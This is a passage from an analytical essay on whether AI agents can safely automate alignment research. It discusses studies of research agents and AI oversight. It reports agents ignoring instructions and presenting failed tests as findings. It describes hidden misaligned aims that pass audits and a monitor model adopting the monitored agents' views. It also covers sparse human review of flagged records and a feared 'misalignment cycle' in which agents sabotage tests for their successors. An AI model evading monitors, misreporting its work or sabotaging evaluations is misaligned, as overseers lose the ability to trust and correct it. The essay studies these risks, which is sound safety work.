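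This is the most encouraging result for the plan, because a weaker model did most of a useful alignment job on a stronger one. But the two models were almost equal in general ability (156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). The experiment also covered only failures that people had already identified and could measure.

### Two questions without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems that no program could score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model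 use, and access to the internet and extra processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed.

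The agents also had trouble keeping to a plan. One set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. They ignored instructions about how often to seek reviews, and both final papers were over the page limit. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. Both used less than half of their budget for using the model.

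These are failures of coherence as well as skill, and they are a problem for the hopeful argument. That argument relies on early systems being too inconsistent to carry out long, hidden plans of their own, but good research also requires carrying out a long plan, so the same inconsistency spoils honest work. An early system may be a safe assistant for an afternoon's work but a poor one for a month-long project, and training it to handle longer projects will probably bring T_c closer.

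Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all the same faults. They found no significant cheating in the main runs. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, which is a good quality in a safety researcher.

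The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When a problem comes with a score, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, so misjudging any one of them does little harm. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself whether an idea is worth another week. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, agents and people created benchmarks together, and people still played a pivotal part in coming up with ideas. This is what we would expect if human judgement matters most before there is anything to score. The paper also reports that current research agents are not good enough at spotting where a piece of work has exploited a loophole, a skill that any AI checker of alignment research would need.

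Another October paper, *ReSI* (2026), uses the same kind of automated experimentation to develop safety training for a particular model's weaknesses, though it still starts from weaknesses that somebody has identified.

### Whether the repairs apply to late systems

Fixing deception in a small language model is useful in itself, but the plan depends on people learning something from it about systems that do not exist yet. The transfer to larger models is some evidence that they can. But in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the researcher was far more capable than the model it repaired, while in the plan the researcher is the weaker of the two.

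The tests could also detect the failures. A later system with a hidden aim might behave well in every audit, which would leave an automated researcher with no score to improve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from versions that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

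Some repairs might help create a late system. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to respond consistently can strengthen misaligned tendencies it already has. A model that stops giving in to pressure from users has become more stable across contexts. That is good if its tendencies are good, but if they are bad, the repair makes an occasional fault consistent. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues had Sonnet address all ten failures together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

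Byrnes doubts that success with language models will carry over at all to the dangerous systems, which he expects to be of the reward-driven, "brain-like" kind described earlier. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he considers the proposal to have weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. He thinks current language models are trustworthy enough for this but not competent enough to make a huge difference. Brain-like systems would be competent, but he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy.

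He also thinks that supervising a stronger system could change the weaker system's own goals. To judge the stronger system's plans, the weaker one has to learn the same new ideas and options, and these might shift its goals in the same direction. METR may have seen a mild version of this in its investigation of the July attack, when the model it used to read the agents' records often adopted the agents' point of view.

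His other objection is that spot checks save very little work. Suppose a system has spent six months planning a new company, and a supervisor wants to check one decision in a thousand. Each decision depends on everything the system has learned about the business in those six months, so the supervisor would have to repeat most of the work to judge even one of them.

If Byrnes is right that late systems will be of a new kind, improving the behaviour of today's models provides little evidence about them. It provides more if late systems are larger language models with more training on tasks. Byrnes's objections are also mainly to AI supervisors, and a language model could help in other ways. For example, it might help people work out what the new systems' reward should be, which he regards as a major unsolved problem. But that is conceptual work, where the evidence that AI systems can do research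 is weakest.

### The same help makes the next system arrive sooner

Developers are using agents to improve capability as well as alignment. According to Anthropic figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

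These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much it achieves, and each company chooses its own measures. They also call for caution because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but didn't mention this in its 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities. METR's estimate, which Pistillo and colleagues also cite, is more informative about speed. It suggests that Anthropic, with help from its internal AI systems, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

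A simple calculation shows why this matters for the plan. Let W be the number of months until late systems would arrive without automation. Suppose automation makes progress towards those systems c times faster and alignment research a times faster. Then

alignment work done in time = W × a ÷ c

measured in months of work at the old speed. Suppose W is 24 months and the alignment problem needs 30. If automation doubles both speeds, researchers still complete only 24 months' worth. They need alignment research to go at least 2.5 times faster to finish, and if it goes only 1.5 times faster, they complete 18 months' worth and are worse off than before. Automation therefore helps only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the arrival of late systems.

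Alignment may instead improve more slowly than capability. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capability research by easily measured results such as revenue, and can try again when it fails. For alignment they have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Their agents could test a method in about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would then take far longer, which could slow alignment research.

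But c need not equal the general speed-up in capability. If systems become coherent only when they learn to examine and repair themselves, better scores on well-specified tasks might bring late systems closer only slowly. If coherence comes from training agents on ever longer projects, the two speed-ups would be much more similar, because developers want agents to do long projects.

Checking is likely to become the slowest step. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the rest of the work took as long as before, removing the wait would make those sessions five times faster, which gives the company a strong incentive to do so. People at Anthropic already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that its automated monitors flag each week. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every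 thousand, people read about one in a million of all records. The plan needs both checkable output and enough time, and here a developer can get more of one by giving up some of the other.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. An early system might be too inconsistent to do that deliberately across several generations. But the shared errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe could pass between generations without any agent intending it. The first coherent system in the chain might then inherit a flaw that its predecessors were too inconsistent to act on.

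For now, people at these companies set the broad direction of research and decide which systems to train and release. They could have their agents spend more time on alignment, and keep people checking the results even when checking slows the work.
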